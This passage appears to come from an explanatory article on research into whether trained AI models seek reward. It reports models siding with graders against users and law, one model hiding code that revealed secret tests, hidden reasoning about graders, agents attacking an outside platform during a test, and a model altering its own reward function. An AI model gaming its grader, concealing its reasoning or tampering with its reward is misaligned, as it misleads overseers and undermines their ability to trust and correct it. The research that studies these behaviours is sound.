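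The same pattern appeared with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and European law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed little change, which suggests that the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority or better at absorbing documents. On two of the four main sets, the evidence for an increase was mixed. Training a model to cheat on tests also strengthened the effect. On one style question, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

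Højmark and colleagues also review findings from other models. In its intermediate submissions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed information about a secret set of tests. A monitor of internal activity found signs that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was reasoning about a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, such unspoken reasoning grew during training, and suppressing the internal representation of the grader lowered the model's reward. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August 2026 that agents that had attacked an outside platform during an OpenAI test seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

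These findings count against the strongest reading of Turner's argument, that training should mostly reinforce thoughts about the task itself, but they don't show that the models pursue reward as AIXI does. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. A model can also follow its grader's preferences without trying to control the grader. Turner similarly distinguishes exploiting a badly specified task, which models often do, from going after the reward signal itself. In an earlier Anthropic experiment designed to lead a model step by step toward tampering, the model altered its own reward function in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

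Turner has said his view would be refuted if an ordinarily trained system chose more reward over finishing its task when it couldn't have both, in more than 70 percent of cases and across many kinds of task. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for example by changing stored scores or deceiving whoever assigns them. The case would be stronger if the model had never read about AI systems that cheat, since it couldn't then be copying a stereotype. The strongest evidence for the argument of Cohen and colleagues would be an agent that gives up progress on its task to find out what physically determines its reward, and then acts on what it learns.

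AIXI Labs' claim would lose support if trained systems' tendency to cater to the grader stopped growing as training continued, or if long-running agents that could see and alter their own scores left them alone and kept asking people about their preferences. The second test would have to hide any monitoring from the agent, because a reward-seeking agent would also leave its scores alone if it expected to be caught.
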